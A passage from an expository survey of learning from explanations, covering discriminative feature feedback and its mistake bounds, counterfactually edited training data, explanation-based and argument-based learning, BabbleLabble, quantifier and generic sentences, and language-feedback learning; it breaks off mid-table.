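After three mistakes, the learner classifies every zebra, horse and cat correctly. With m groups, it makes at most m² mistakes, or nine for three groups. Each mistake adds one feature to one rule, so the number of mistakes equals the total number of features in the rules. The teacher's features apply to whole groups, so a rule stays true of every case in its own group. No group gets a second rule, so there are at most m rules. A rule starts with one feature, and each feature added later excludes at least one more group, so no rule has more than m features.

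This argument does not depend on how many features the animals have, because the learner uses only features that the teacher has named. For instance, a decision tree with ten leaves gives ten groups, and any two leaves with different labels differ on the feature where their branches part. The learner makes at most 100 mistakes while learning the tree, or 40 if the teacher uses only four different features. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that no algorithm can improve on the order of m² mistakes in the worst case.

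The bound is only useful if m is small. With enough features, any labelling fits the model because every case can form its own group, but the learner then cannot generalise. The teacher may also need a complicated "feature" to separate two groups at once, because the model allows features that combine simpler ones. One reviewer's main concern in the NeurIPS reviews of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) was that the scheme seems to shift all the work of building the model to the user.

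A small demonstration partly supports this objection. Dasgupta and colleagues used a dataset of 101 animals with seven classes and 21 yes-or-no features. A program played the teacher and picked at random among the features that distinguished the two animals being compared. In the run they report, the learner made 14 mistakes, and its final rules contained 14 features, all supplied by the teacher. But the teacher only had to name differences, such as that a sea snake has no fins, unlike the herring the learner had cited. The learner built the classifier's rules from these answers, including separate rules for land and aquatic reptiles.

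### How much a difference can tell the learner

The component model describes only one kind of teacher. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, define a teacher as a pair of functions (ℓ, ψ). The labelling function ℓ gives the correct label of each case. The feedback function ψ gives the feature that the teacher would name for a new case x and a cited case x̂:

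$$\ell(x) \ne \ell(\hat x) \;\Rightarrow\; \psi(x,\hat x) = \phi, \quad \text{with } \phi(x) = \text{true and } \phi(\hat x) = \text{false}$$

The learner starts with a teacher class, the set of teachers it considers possible. This class replaces the hypothesis class and also defines what explanations mean, because it pairs each labelling rule with the features that someone who knew the rule might name. After a mistake, the learner can discard every teacher that would have given a different label or named a different feature.

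The discriminative feature feedback (DFF) dimension measures how hard a teacher class is to learn. It is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force, whatever the learner predicts and cites. The opponent chooses the cases and the teacher's replies as the learner plays, but at least one teacher in the class must remain consistent with all the replies. The dimension also depends on which labelled cases the learner has at the start, since these are the first it can cite.

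Bar Oz and colleagues prove that this dimension is the optimal mistake bound for a learner that makes no random choices. Their best learner picks the prediction and citation that would leave the lowest dimension after the worst possible correction, so every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one. Calculating the dimension may be impractical, so the result shows what a learner could achieve but may not give a practical way to build one.

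The Littlestone dimension is the corresponding number for labels alone. It is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on a learner who receives only the correct label after each prediction, provided that some hypothesis in the class fits every label. Comparing the two dimensions shows how many mistakes explanations can prevent.

In the most extreme example, explanations reduce the worst-case number of mistakes from infinite to one. Each case has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and the label equals one of them, but the learner doesn't know which. To explain why two cases have different labels, the teacher names that feature (or its negation). The learner starts with one case in which every feature is 0, labelled 0, and one in which every feature is 1, labelled 1. It can predict 0 and cite the first case until it makes a mistake. The teacher then names the feature that determines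 all the labels, so the learner makes no more mistakes and the DFF dimension is 1.

With labels alone, the opponent can present a case in which infinitely many of the remaining candidate features are 0 and infinitely many are 1. Whatever the learner predicts, the opponent declares the other label, and infinitely many candidates survive. The opponent can repeat this forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. With only 1,024 features, each mistake could halve the candidates, and the opponent could force ten mistakes instead of one.

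This teacher's explanation is the entire rule, so the comparison favours explanations as much as possible. Bar Oz and colleagues also consider a teacher who always names the feature "is this very case". This feature meets the protocol's requirement, since it is true of the new case and false of the cited one, but it gives the learner no information beyond the label. The DFF dimension then equals the Littlestone dimension. The benefit of naming a difference therefore depends on how the teacher selects it.

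Their relaxed version of the component model lies between these extremes. A component is now a list of required features with a label, and cases that fit no component get a default label. Two components no longer need a single feature that separates them. Suppose three kinds of mushroom are poisonous, each defined by at most four features, and all others are safe. If the learner calls a safe mushroom poisonous and cites a fly agaric, the teacher might answer "no ring". The learner can infer that a ring is a defining feature of the fly agaric's kind. If the learner calls a poisonous mushroom safe, the teacher names a defining feature of that mushroom's kind.

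Each mistake can thus reveal one new requirement. There are at most 3 × 4 = 12 requirements, so the learner makes at most 12 mistakes, however many other features mushrooms have. More generally, with R components of at most M features each, the DFF dimension is at most RM, and Bar Oz and colleagues construct a natural case that reaches this limit.

### Teachers who make mistakes

A teacher might say that the horse differs from the zebra because it has a saddle. The saddle distinguishes these two animals, but it doesn't distinguish horses from zebras in general. The learner would write the rule "saddle → horse" and call the next unsaddled horse a zebra. A teacher may also give a wrong label, or meet an animal such as the platypus that fits no simple rule. Dasgupta and Sabato call these deviations exceptions.

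In principle, the original algorithm could treat an exception as a group of its own, but this can greatly increase the number of groups. Suppose 1,000 features occur in every combination, and all cases have the same label except one. For each feature, there is an ordinary case that differs from the exception in that feature alone. No two of these cases can share a group, because no single feature separates them both from the exception. One exception therefore turns one group into 1,001, and m² grows from 1 to over a million.

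Dasgupta and Sabato's solution is to wait for repeated evidence before adding a feature to a rule. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) shows that a much simpler change gives a better bound. In her version, a rule based on correct feedback never needs more than m − 1 features, so the learner deletes any rule that reaches m. An exception can then spoil a rule only temporarily. The table gives the bounds for k exceptions. The first method's bound is for the worst case, in which all exceptions may involve the same feature.

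| Method | Most mistakes | 10 groups, 5 exceptions | 10 groups, 100 exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait for repeated evidence | (m + k)((k + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2) | 915 | 111,210 |
| delete rules that grow too long | m(m − 1) + mk | 140 | 1,090 |
| repair single features, if every group has its own label | 2m(m − 1) + 6k, on average | 210 | 780 |

In the last method, the learner can tell from a wrong prediction which rule to repair, because only one group has the correct label. It can remove a single bad feature instead of discarding the whole rule. Sabato leaves open whether a similar bound holds when groups share labels.

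These figures hold even if the exceptions come at the worst possible moments. If cases arrive at random, 1% are exceptions and there are ten groups, deleting long rules guarantees an eventual mistake rate of at most 10%. Sabato also gives an algorithm whose mistake rate approaches 1%. It uses the teacher's explanations to find which features matter and then fits a rule to ordinary labels, but it is too slow to be practical.

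Bar Oz and colleagues bound the number of mistakes for every teacher class, given its dimension d and at most k exceptions. The learner runs the optimal algorithm and restarts it whenever it has made d + 1 mistakes since the last start. It can make that many only if there was an exception during the run, so it restarts at most k times and makes at most k(d + 1) + d mistakes in total, which is 77 when d = 12 and k = 5. For some teacher classes this bound can hardly be improved, because the paper also proves that every learner can be made to average at least (k + 1)d − k − 2 mistakes, which is 65 in the same example.

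As a result, a finite dimension does not guarantee a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the number of mistakes beyond the k that the exceptions account for, and an algorithm is no-regret if regret divided by the number of rounds approaches zero. A finite Littlestone dimension guarantees such an algorithm when the feedback is labels alone. With explanations, however, there are classes of dimension at most 3 for which an opponent who uses exceptions in about one round in twelve can make every learner err in about one round in six, however long training lasts.

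The proof uses secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a secret into pieces. Two points on a straight line determine the height at which it crosses the vertical axis, but one point is compatible with every height. Similarly, any d pieces reveal the whole secret, but d − 1 reveal nothing. Bar Oz and colleagues construct teachers whose named features are pieces of a secret that encodes the labelling rule. The learner cannot combine pieces given for different cited cases. If the teacher wrongly labels a case and the learner later cites it, the pieces given for that case are useless, and the learner can't discover this until it has made about d mistakes.

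No person explains labels like this, so the proof is weak evidence that learning from ordinary teachers would fail. Other teacher classes have no-regret algorithms, including those with uninformative explanations and a finite Littlestone dimension. A learner can also ignore the explanations whenever the Littlestone dimension is finite. The guarantee therefore fails only for tasks that cannot be learned from labels alone within a fixed number of mistakes, which are also the tasks where explanations can help most. It is still unknown which properties of a teacher class make it tolerant of errors.

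### Showing a difference by editing an example

A teacher can also show a difference without naming it, by changing a case just enough to change its label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to rewrite film reviews to reverse their verdicts. The new review had to be coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. One editor turned "worst" into "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars into 8. The learner trains on both versions as ordinary labelled examples.

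An edited review resembles the contrast examples that Zaidan and colleagues made by deleting highlighted phrases, but it has a new label and is a complete text. The pair of reviews gives the edit its meaning, because everything the editor left alone occurs once with each label and so cannot account for the difference between them. In the earlier linear example, where the answer is x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁ in training, an edit changes (1, 1) with answer 1 into (−1, 1) with answer −1. The only weights that fit both are (1, 0), which is the correct rule.

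Kaushik and colleagues collected one edited version for each of about 1,700 training reviews. Their table of results, in part, gives the percentage of reviews that a support vector machine and BERT classified correctly:

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
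| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The support vector machine trained on original reviews did no better than chance on edited ones. It had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism. Editors left these words unchanged, so training on both versions removed the association. With the same number of training texts, using both versions lowered accuracy on original reviews by about 1.5 points.

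The edited test reviews came from the same pool of editors as the edited training reviews, so those columns exaggerate the benefit. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) argues that testing on other real datasets, where they exist, is generally more informative. Kaushik and colleagues also tested on other datasets. With 3,400 training texts, replacing half the originals with edits raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. The support vector machine's accuracy rose by between two and six points.

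Edits take more work than labels. Editors needed about five minutes per review, and the whole project, which also covered sentence pairs, cost $10,778. When two people edited the same review, their changes overlapped by only about a quarter on average. An edit therefore gives the learner only one of the many differences that would have changed the label.

### What the editors left unchanged

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, showed how this can do harm. In one example, the first sentence says that a woman's two children are eating pizza, and the second says that the two children are eating something. An editor makes the sentences contradict each other by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have worked, but because the number is the same in both versions, the learner gets the impression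 that the number doesn't matter.

Adding a third feature to the linear example shows the same problem. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both reliable signs of the answer, x₃ is a shortcut, and all three are always equal in training. The minimum-norm fit gives each a weight of 1/3. If an editor changes only x₁, the weights become (1, 0, 0), and the model ignores both x₂ and the shortcut. Joshi and He analysed a linear model in which the shortcut is as strong a signal as the reliable features combined. Training on edits gave a larger error than training without them whenever the edited features carried less than about 77% of the reliable signal (measured by the squared length of their mean).

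They then sorted real edits of sentence pairs by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 pairs, and a baseline model was trained on the same number of unedited pairs. The model trained on inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for the baseline, but only 55.0% on pairs where the edit added or removed a negation, compared with 69.3% for the baseline. Including more types of edit in the same number of training pairs improved accuracy on sentence pairs from other sources.

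Discriminative feature feedback is less prone to this problem because the teacher responds to the learner's mistakes. A learner that relied only on the verb would eventually make a mistake about the three children, and the teacher would then name the number as the difference. Edits that people write before training reflect the editors' habits, regardless of what the learner gets wrong.

These habits can also create shortcuts. Editors often produced a contradiction by adding "not", so the edited data linked negation to contradiction even more strongly than the original data. On difficult pairs with a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% with unedited training data to 55.7% with edits. Joshi and He found that edits helped on sentence pairs from other sources only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Training on the full set of edits left BERT's accuracy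 roughly unchanged (60.2% against 59.7%) and lowered the stronger RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2020), who found that edits did not improve generalisation on this task, and Bowman and colleagues (2020), who found that an edited example costs about as much as a new one. Edits have worked better for film reviews, perhaps because a reviewer's opinion appears in many places and a thorough editor has to change most of them.

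Language models now write many of the edits. In *SALAD* (2025), the prompt indicates which kinds of word tend to determine the label, and the model changes as few of them as possible. In *iFlip* (2026), a model revises its edit in response to feedback. On a set of news articles, its edits changed the label more than two and a half times as often as those of some earlier methods, which suggests that many model-written edits had been failing to change the label, their main purpose. *DISCO*, as *COFFEQA* (2026) describes it, uses a second model to filter out bad edits before training a smaller model. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, training on model-written edits generally made classifiers more robust in all the languages tested. Using a language model removes much of the cost of producing edits, but the edits then reflect what that model treats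 as the relevant difference. If the model relies on a shortcut, it may edit the shortcut and leave the real reason unchanged, and the learner will wrongly conclude from the pair that the shortcut determines the label.

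## Explanations that state a rule or an argument

A teacher can also state a general rule that connects a feature to a label, such as "a light object with a handle can be lifted". The learner doesn't have to work out this rule from pairs of cases, and a computer can combine several rules into a longer argument. But most rules people can state have exceptions. A learner that treats every rule as strictly true will repeat the teacher's mistakes, while one that treats rules as hints may need a lot of other data to learn much from them.

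### Explanations as proofs

In explanation-based learning, the learner builds its own explanation of each example, as a proof from general rules that the teacher supplies in advance. The method of Mitchell and colleagues needs four inputs, which they illustrate with a cup:

- a definition: a cup is an open vessel that is stable and liftable
- an example: a particular cup, with its parts, its colour and its owner, Edgar
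- background rules, or a domain theory: a light object with a handle is liftable, an object with a flat bottom is stable, and an object with a hollow that points upwards is an open vessel
- a requirement for the form of the answer: only structural features may appear in it, because the purpose is to recognise cups by sight

The learner first proves that Edgar's cup meets the definition. It then works backwards through the proof, from the definition to the features, and keeps only the conditions that some step needed. The resulting rule is that any light object with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow is a cup. The rule leaves out the colour and the owner because no step used them.

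For the cup, this amounts to replacing "Edgar's cup" with "any object" throughout the proof. Replacing names is not enough in another of their examples, where a box is safe to stack on an end table because it is lighter than the table. The box has volume 1 and density 0.1. The background rules multiply these to get its weight and give an end table an assumed weight of 5. Replacing only the names would produce a rule about objects with exactly that volume and density. Working backwards through the proof gives the condition it needs, that volume times density is less than 5. A learner that only compared examples would first have to consider a vast number of simpler conditions, such as whether the owners of the box and the table are of different sexes.

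The learned rule is sufficient but not necessary, since a tea bowl without a handle may be a cup for some other reason. The rule also follows entirely from the definition and the background rules. The example rules out no hypothesis that these had left open. It only shows the learner which of their many consequences is worth writing down. Mitchell and colleagues point out that without the requirement on the form of the answer, the definition itself would be a correct answer and there would be nothing to learn.

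Errors in the theory therefore become errors in the rule. If the table really weighs 2, the learner will still approve a box that weighs 4. It will also call a light bucket a cup, because the bucket has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow. If the theory is incomplete, the learner may learn nothing. Without the rule about handles, it cannot prove that Edgar's cup is liftable, and the label "cup" doesn't help it finish the proof.

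ANALOGY, a program by Winston and colleagues, used descriptions of familiar objects instead of general rules. The descriptions included causal links, for example that a brick's flat bottom makes it stable and a suitcase's handle makes it liftable. The program explained the cup by analogy with these objects and then generalised each link to all objects. Mitchell and colleagues consider such explanations plausible but see no valid basis for generalising from them. The program treated a flat bottom as sufficient for stability because it made one brick stable, but a tall, narrow vase with a flat bottom falls over easily.

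### Reasons that other reasons can override

Martin Možina and colleagues gave explanations a weaker meaning in argument-based machine learning. Their learner finds if-then rules from labelled examples, and the teacher can attach a reason to some examples. A rule that covers such an example must include the reason among its conditions, though it can add others.

Suppose the learner is searching for a rule of the form "a mushroom with these features is poisonous" that covers the fly agaric, which has white gills, a ring and a red cap. The rule can use any combination of the three features, including none, so there are 2³ = 8 possible rules. The explanation "because it has white gills" leaves the four that mention white gills. A learner that treated this reason as complete would keep only "white gills mean poison", and would have to reject that rule after seeing an oyster mushroom, which has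 white gills but is edible. The argument-based learner would reject that rule too, but would still have the three that add the ring, the red cap or both.

The requirement also applies only to rules that cover this mushroom. The learner can have a separate rule that red caps mean poison, so a case with two good reasons for its label causes no problem. A wrong reason still does, because every rule that covers the mushroom has to include it.

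Machine coaching lets one reason override another. In *Machine Coaching*, Michael (2019) imagines a phone assistant that starts with general rules, including that a user who is at work and in a meeting does not want interruptions, and that the assistant should then silence calls. The user misses a call during a meeting and asks why the phone didn't ring. The assistant cites the day, the time, the meeting and the rules it applied. The user replies, "You may interrupt me when my spouse calls!" The assistant adds this as a new rule and gives it priority over the rule about meetings, which still applies to other callers.

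A rule that others can override is called defeasible. To decide what follows from a set of such rules, the assistant takes three steps:

1. It builds arguments, which are chains of facts and rules that lead to a conclusion.
2. It checks which arguments attack each other. An argument attacks another if it concludes the opposite of one of the other's steps, unless the rule behind that step has priority over the attacker's last rule.
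3. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, discards the arguments that these attack, and repeats this until nothing changes.

When the spouse calls during a meeting, there is one argument that the assistant may interrupt and another that it may not. The first argument relies on the new rule, which has priority, so only its attack counts and the assistant lets the phone ring. If neither rule had priority, the arguments would attack each other and the assistant would accept neither.

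The assistant could also have learned from the user's behaviour. If the user kept accepting the spouse's calls despite the silenced phone, the assistant would eventually revise its rules, but it might revise the wrong one. If the user is travelling overseas and only the spouse calls between midnight and 6am, the assistant would be equally justified in concluding that the user doesn't mind calls at night. The user's sentence rules out that conclusion the first time the problem occurs.

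Michael proves that a learner can acquire a person's rules efficiently from this kind of advice. In his protocol, the teacher inspects the rules behind the learner's decision and objects if a rule is unfamiliar, contributes nothing or is missing, or if the learner has overlooked a counterargument it cannot answer. The learner then corrects its rules, and within polynomial time the teacher rarely has anything left to object to. The proof assumes that the teacher always follows the protocol and that the teacher's own rules have a strict order of priority. It guarantees only that the learner will satisfy the teacher, so the learner would also acquire the teacher's false beliefs. Michael hypothesizes that people could comfortably give such advice, but his position paper does not include a user study.

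### Turning sentences into labels

Both methods need reasons in a formal language, but people prefer to write ordinary sentences, which then have to be translated. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) describes BabbleLabble, a system that turns each sentence of explanation into a labelling function, a small program that labels new texts or abstains. In one task, the learner decides whether a news sentence implies that two people are married. An annotator labels one sentence "true" because the phrase "her husband" is within three words of the second person's name. The resulting function answers "true" whenever this condition holds and otherwise abstains. The system therefore treats the explanation as a sufficient but fallible reason for the label, with no implications for other sentences.

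The translation is deliberately crude. A parser with 200 rule templates produces every interpretation it can find and skips words it doesn't know. Filters then remove the interpretations that make no sense. The most important filter discards any interpretation that gives the wrong label for the annotator's own example. If an annotator writes that "his wife" comes "right before" a name, "right" could mean "immediately" or "to the right", and the second interpretation mislabels the example. Other filters remove interpretations that give every text the same label or duplicate another, and the system keeps only the most specific remaining interpretation of each sentence.

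The surviving functions often disagree, so BabbleLabble estimates each one's accuracy from how often it conflicts with the others, without using any correct labels, and weights its votes accordingly. Suppose a function that is right 90% of the time answers "married" and one that is right 60% of the time answers "not married". The odds in favour of "married" are (0.9/0.1) / (0.6/0.4) = 6, a probability of about 0.86. An ordinary classifier trains on these probabilities and can pick up signs that no annotator mentioned. In a task about chemicals that cause diseases, one of the strongest was the phrase "could produce a".

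Hancock and colleagues compared 30 explanations with ordinary labels on three tasks. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Writing 30 explanations took about as long as giving 60 labels.

| Task | F1, 30 explanations | F1, 60 labels | Labels needed for the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
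| Married couples | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Chemicals and diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Proteins and kinases | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the explanations. The system also used between about 5,500 and 22,000 unlabelled examples, and the researchers tuned both methods on between 773 and 2,796 labelled ones. The annotators saw a list of the expressions that the parser supported. For the diseases, someone translated existing labelling programs from code into English, so nobody was explaining labels. With enough ordinary labels, plain training did better than training with explanations.

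Only 10 to 23% of the parser's interpretations were correct before filtering, compared with 84 to 89% afterwards. Without the filters, the average F1 score fell from 46.6 to 31.2. But replacing the parser's output with perfect handmade translations raised the score only from 46.6 to 46.8. The wrong interpretations that survived the filters were on average almost as accurate as the right ones.

The annotators' own rules were often not the best available. Hancock and colleagues took the correct translations of the explanations and changed one element at a time, and 57% of the time they found a variant that was more accurate than the original. For instance, one annotator explained that "husband" occurs right before the first person's name. That rule was right only 13.6% of the time, whereas "right before the second person's name" was right 66.2% of the time. The researchers used the test answers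 to find these variants, so some of the improvements are probably luck. Still, the annotator had pointed to the right word but the wrong person's name, and an exact translation would have kept that mistake.

Imperfect parsing is harmless only if the system can compensate for it. In 2017, Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell used parsed explanations as extra features for a classifier that learned from ordinary labels. When Hancock and colleagues tried this method with the same explanations, the average score was 37.1 with their parser and 42.3 with perfect translations. This method does not benefit from unlabelled texts.

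The parser mostly failed on unfamiliar wording. It could parse "X comes before Y" but not "the order of appearance is X, Y". Hartmann and Sonntag mention methods that can label a new text even when it doesn't exactly meet the condition in an explanation. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) uses a language model to write the labelling functions, and argues that a more accurate parser would let people give looser and more informative explanations. It also describes a system in which one explanation improved performance about as much as 13 to 30 labelled examples.

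### What "usually" means

BabbleLabble has to estimate how reliable each reason is, but teachers often indicate this themselves with words such as "usually" and "rarely". In *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification*, Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2018) translated these words into probabilities and trained classifiers without labelled examples. They set the probabilities by intuition: 0.95 for "always", 0.70 for "usually", 0.50 for "often", 0.30 for "sometimes", 0.10 for "rarely" and 0.05 for "never".

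The parser also has to determine which group the probability applies to. "Emails that I reply to are usually important" gives the probability that an email with a reply is important, while "I usually reply to important emails" gives the probability that an important email gets a reply. Suppose "usually" means 70% of the time, and someone has replied to 100 of 1,000 emails. By the first sentence, 70 of those 100 are important. By the second, if 50 of the 1,000 emails are important, 35 of them got a reply, so only 35 of the 100 emails with a reply are important.

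Each sentence becomes a condition on averages over the unlabelled data. For the first sentence it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{important emails with a reply}] - 0.7 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{emails with a reply}] = 0$$

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the program looks for label probabilities q that stay close to the classifier's current predictions p while meeting the conditions as far as possible. It minimises

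$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \lambda\,\lVert \mathbb{E}_q[\phi] - b\rVert^2$$

where KL measures how far q is from p, and the second term is a penalty for violating the teacher's conditions. In the second step, the program retrains the classifier on q. Because the conditions are only penalties, the teacher's sentences can contradict each other without leaving the learner with no hypothesis.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this on 50 artificial tasks with coloured shapes. Crowdworkers looked at examples of two groups of shapes and wrote an average of 4.3 sentences per task to help someone else tell the groups apart.

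| What the learner used | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Sentences, with a probability for each quantifier | 75.1 |
| Sentences, with each probability rounded to 0 or 1 | 67.9 |
| Sentences, with the same probability for every quantifier | 54.5 |
| Eight labelled examples and no sentences | 73.7 |
| The best possible classifier | 83.1 |

A random classifier scored 52.4%, so the sentences were nearly useless without the differences between "usually", "sometimes" and "rarely". Treating "usually" as "always" recovered much of the benefit but scored seven points lower than using the rough probabilities.

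Small changes to the assumed probabilities made little difference to the results. When Srivastava and colleagues checked how often the workers' statements actually held, "rarely" and "often" roughly matched the assumed values, but "likely" meant a much higher probability than 0.70. "Sometimes" covered too wide a range for any single number to represent it well. Srivastava and colleagues also note that the values may shift with the context, for example when the label is a rare disease.

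The method needs a quantifier, and many explanations don't have one. In a collection of sentences about categories of email, only about a third had one. The program ignored the rest, such as "Emails from my boss are important".

### Generic sentences and toy trucks

Sentences of this kind are called generics. They state what is characteristic of a group and can be true despite exceptions, but their meaning can't be reduced to a fixed probability. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only female ducks do, so the learner can't simply read a generic as "usually".

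Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025), in *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, used generics to teach a program to recognise toy trucks. The learner begins without knowing which types of truck exist, and it is unreliable at recognising their parts. When it misclassifies a truck, the teacher corrects the label. What happens next depends on the strategy:

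- With labels only, the conversation ends there.
- With generics, the teacher asks why the learner gave its answer. The learner can't explain, so the teacher names the parts that distinguish the two types, for example "missile trucks have rocket launchers, and dump trucks have dumpers".
- With generics and explanations, the learner can point to a part and answer that it thought this was a dumper. If it wasn't, the teacher says so, and the learner stores the image of that part as an example of what a dumper is not. If it was, the teacher might add that container trucks have dumpers too, and that they differ from dump trucks in the cabin.

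"Dump trucks have dumpers" is a rule from the type to the part, but the learner needs to infer the type from the part, so the program uses each generic in both directions. It penalises concluding that a truck is a dump truck but has no dumper, or that it has a dumper but belongs to no type known to have one. In effect, the program assumes that only the types the teacher has mentioned have dumpers, which is why the remark about container trucks matters.

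The program gives each of these penalties a weight of 0.99. Suppose this means that a conclusion incurring either penalty keeps only 1% of its probability before rescaling, and that nothing else in the image indicates the type. If the learner assigns probability p to there being a dumper, the truck is a dump truck with probability (p + 0.01(1 − p)) / 1.01. This is about 0.97 when p is 0.98, but only 0.75 when p is 0.75. The usefulness of even an almost certain rule is therefore limited by how well the learner recognises the parts it mentions.

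In the experiments, a program acted as the teacher. Park and colleagues counted the learner's mistakes over 120 trucks and averaged the counts over 30 sequences. The easier task had four types of truck that differed only in their load. The harder task had five types, and the learner sometimes had to tell two similar cabins apart. An extended version of the paper (2024) gives the learner's initial accuracy at recognising parts, which was 75%, 89% or 98% depending on the condition.

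In the easier task, a learner with poor part recognition made the fewest mistakes with generics and explanations, more with generics alone, and the most with labels only. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁶). In the harder task, however, the learner did worse with generics alone than with labels only. It interpreted the form of the teacher's rules correctly but often confused the two cabins, so it applied true rules to the wrong trucks. Letting the teacher correct the learner's explanations removed this disadvantage and gave a marginal advantage over labels.

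Generics alone helped again when the learner started with better part recognition. Adding explanations reduced mistakes further at 75% and 89% (p = 0.015 and 0.005), but the improvement at 98% was not significant (p = 0.187), presumably because few parts still needed correcting. These results provide little evidence about exceptions, since every truck had the parts characteristic of its type and the teacher was never wrong. Park and colleagues leave generics with exceptions to future work.

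### How much people can state

The main objection to teaching with rules is that people can predict things they can't explain, which is one of the limits Tan described. This objection applies most strongly to explanation-based learning, which needs a theory complete enough to prove the label. A defeasible rule requires much less. The phone's owner only had to name the interruption that had just gone wrong, not list every acceptable one in advance.

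The experiment with shapes gives a rough measure of how much is lost when people put what they have learned into words. The workers who wrote the sentences scored 80.2% when they classified new shapes themselves. People who read only the sentences scored 73.4%, and the program scored 75.1%. The workers therefore passed on most of what they had learned, even though their sentences contained bad grammar and sometimes incorrect information. Srivastava and colleagues caution that the human readers may have been tired, so the program's small lead over them needs confirmation.

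But the shapes had only a few attributes, such as colour, border and size, which everyone can name. Similarly, the evidence in the marriage task was words that annotators could quote. The truck cabins are a better test of the objection, and there the teacher's rule did not help until the learner had also seen examples of the parts. When features are hard to describe, a rule can direct the learner's attention, but the learner still needs examples to understand its terms.

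Weaker meanings also require less work from the teacher but more data. A proof can justify a rule from one example, whereas BabbleLabble needed thousands of unlabelled texts to determine which explanations were reliable. In a field with few examples of any kind, a teacher may have to state rules precisely. Michael expects machine coaching to suit repetitive everyday tasks in which users can put their preferences into words and mistakes have no serious consequences, such as silencing a phone, but not identifying edible mushrooms.

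## Free-text criticism read by a language model

A parser with a fixed list of templates can't read most criticism, because people write it in ordinary prose. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment that a summary is mostly accurate but overlooks the main character's motivation. No designer would have written a template for this comment, but a language model can judge which new summaries would satisfy the person who wrote it. These case-by-case judgements then serve as the comment's semantics.

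### A verifier in place of a parser

Xu and colleagues describe a learner that takes an action a in each round, such as submitting a summary, and receives a comment c from a teacher. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The learner's regret is the total reward it misses by not taking the best action in every round.

A hypothesis, η, is a text that describes the task, for example "the user enjoys fantasy films from this century". It has to be detailed enough to determine the reward of every action and the comments that the action would receive. The framework makes three assumptions:

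- The learner knows the reward mapping. Given any hypothesis, it can work out the reward r_η(a) of each action, though it doesn't know which hypothesis is true.
- The learner has access to a hypothesis verifier, a function ℓ(a, c, η) that scores how badly a hypothesis fits a comment on an action. The score is 0 if they are consistent and at most 1 if they are not.
- The feedback is unbiased. If η is true, then no other hypothesis has a lower average score than η on the comments the teacher would make.

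The third assumption allows the verifier to misjudge individual comments as long as its mistakes don't favour a wrong hypothesis on average. The learner also doesn't have to predict the teacher's words, which a speaker model would require.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the verifier with a coin whose probability of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner bets on heads and the reply is "match". A simple verifier gives a loss of 1 to any hypothesis that makes the reply impossible, so it rejects 0 and accepts the other two. If the coin came up tails and the teacher added that the coin seems tail-heavy, a suitable verifier could reject 0.5. But the simple verifier ignores how probable the replies are under each hypothesis it accepts. If a hundred bets on heads produced ten matches, 0.1 would be far more probable than 0.5, yet it would give both a loss of zero.

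### The transfer eluder dimension

How much a learner gains from comments depends on how quickly the comments determine the rewards it can't see. The transfer eluder dimension measures this. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, before each action, hypotheses that fit all the earlier comments can still disagree about that action's reward.

Formally, an action a is ε-dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

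$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{c\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}[\ell(a_i,c,\eta)]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le \varepsilon^2$$

also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε. Here f_η′(aᵢ) is the distribution of comments on aᵢ if η′ is true, and ℓᵐⁱⁿ is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves on those comments. The sum therefore measures how much worse η fits the comments than the best hypothesis does. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, no action is ε′-dependent on the ones before it. It adapts the eluder dimension of Russo and Van Roy (2013), which compares past rewards instead of comments.

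Xu and colleagues calculate the dimension for a learner that must find a hidden solution to a mathematics problem. The solution has L steps with S options each, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 only if every step is right. The table applies their results to five steps with ten options each. The last column adds the largest number of failed attempts a careful learner could make.

| Teacher's reply to a wrong solution | Order of growth | With S = 10 and L = 5 | Most failed attempts |
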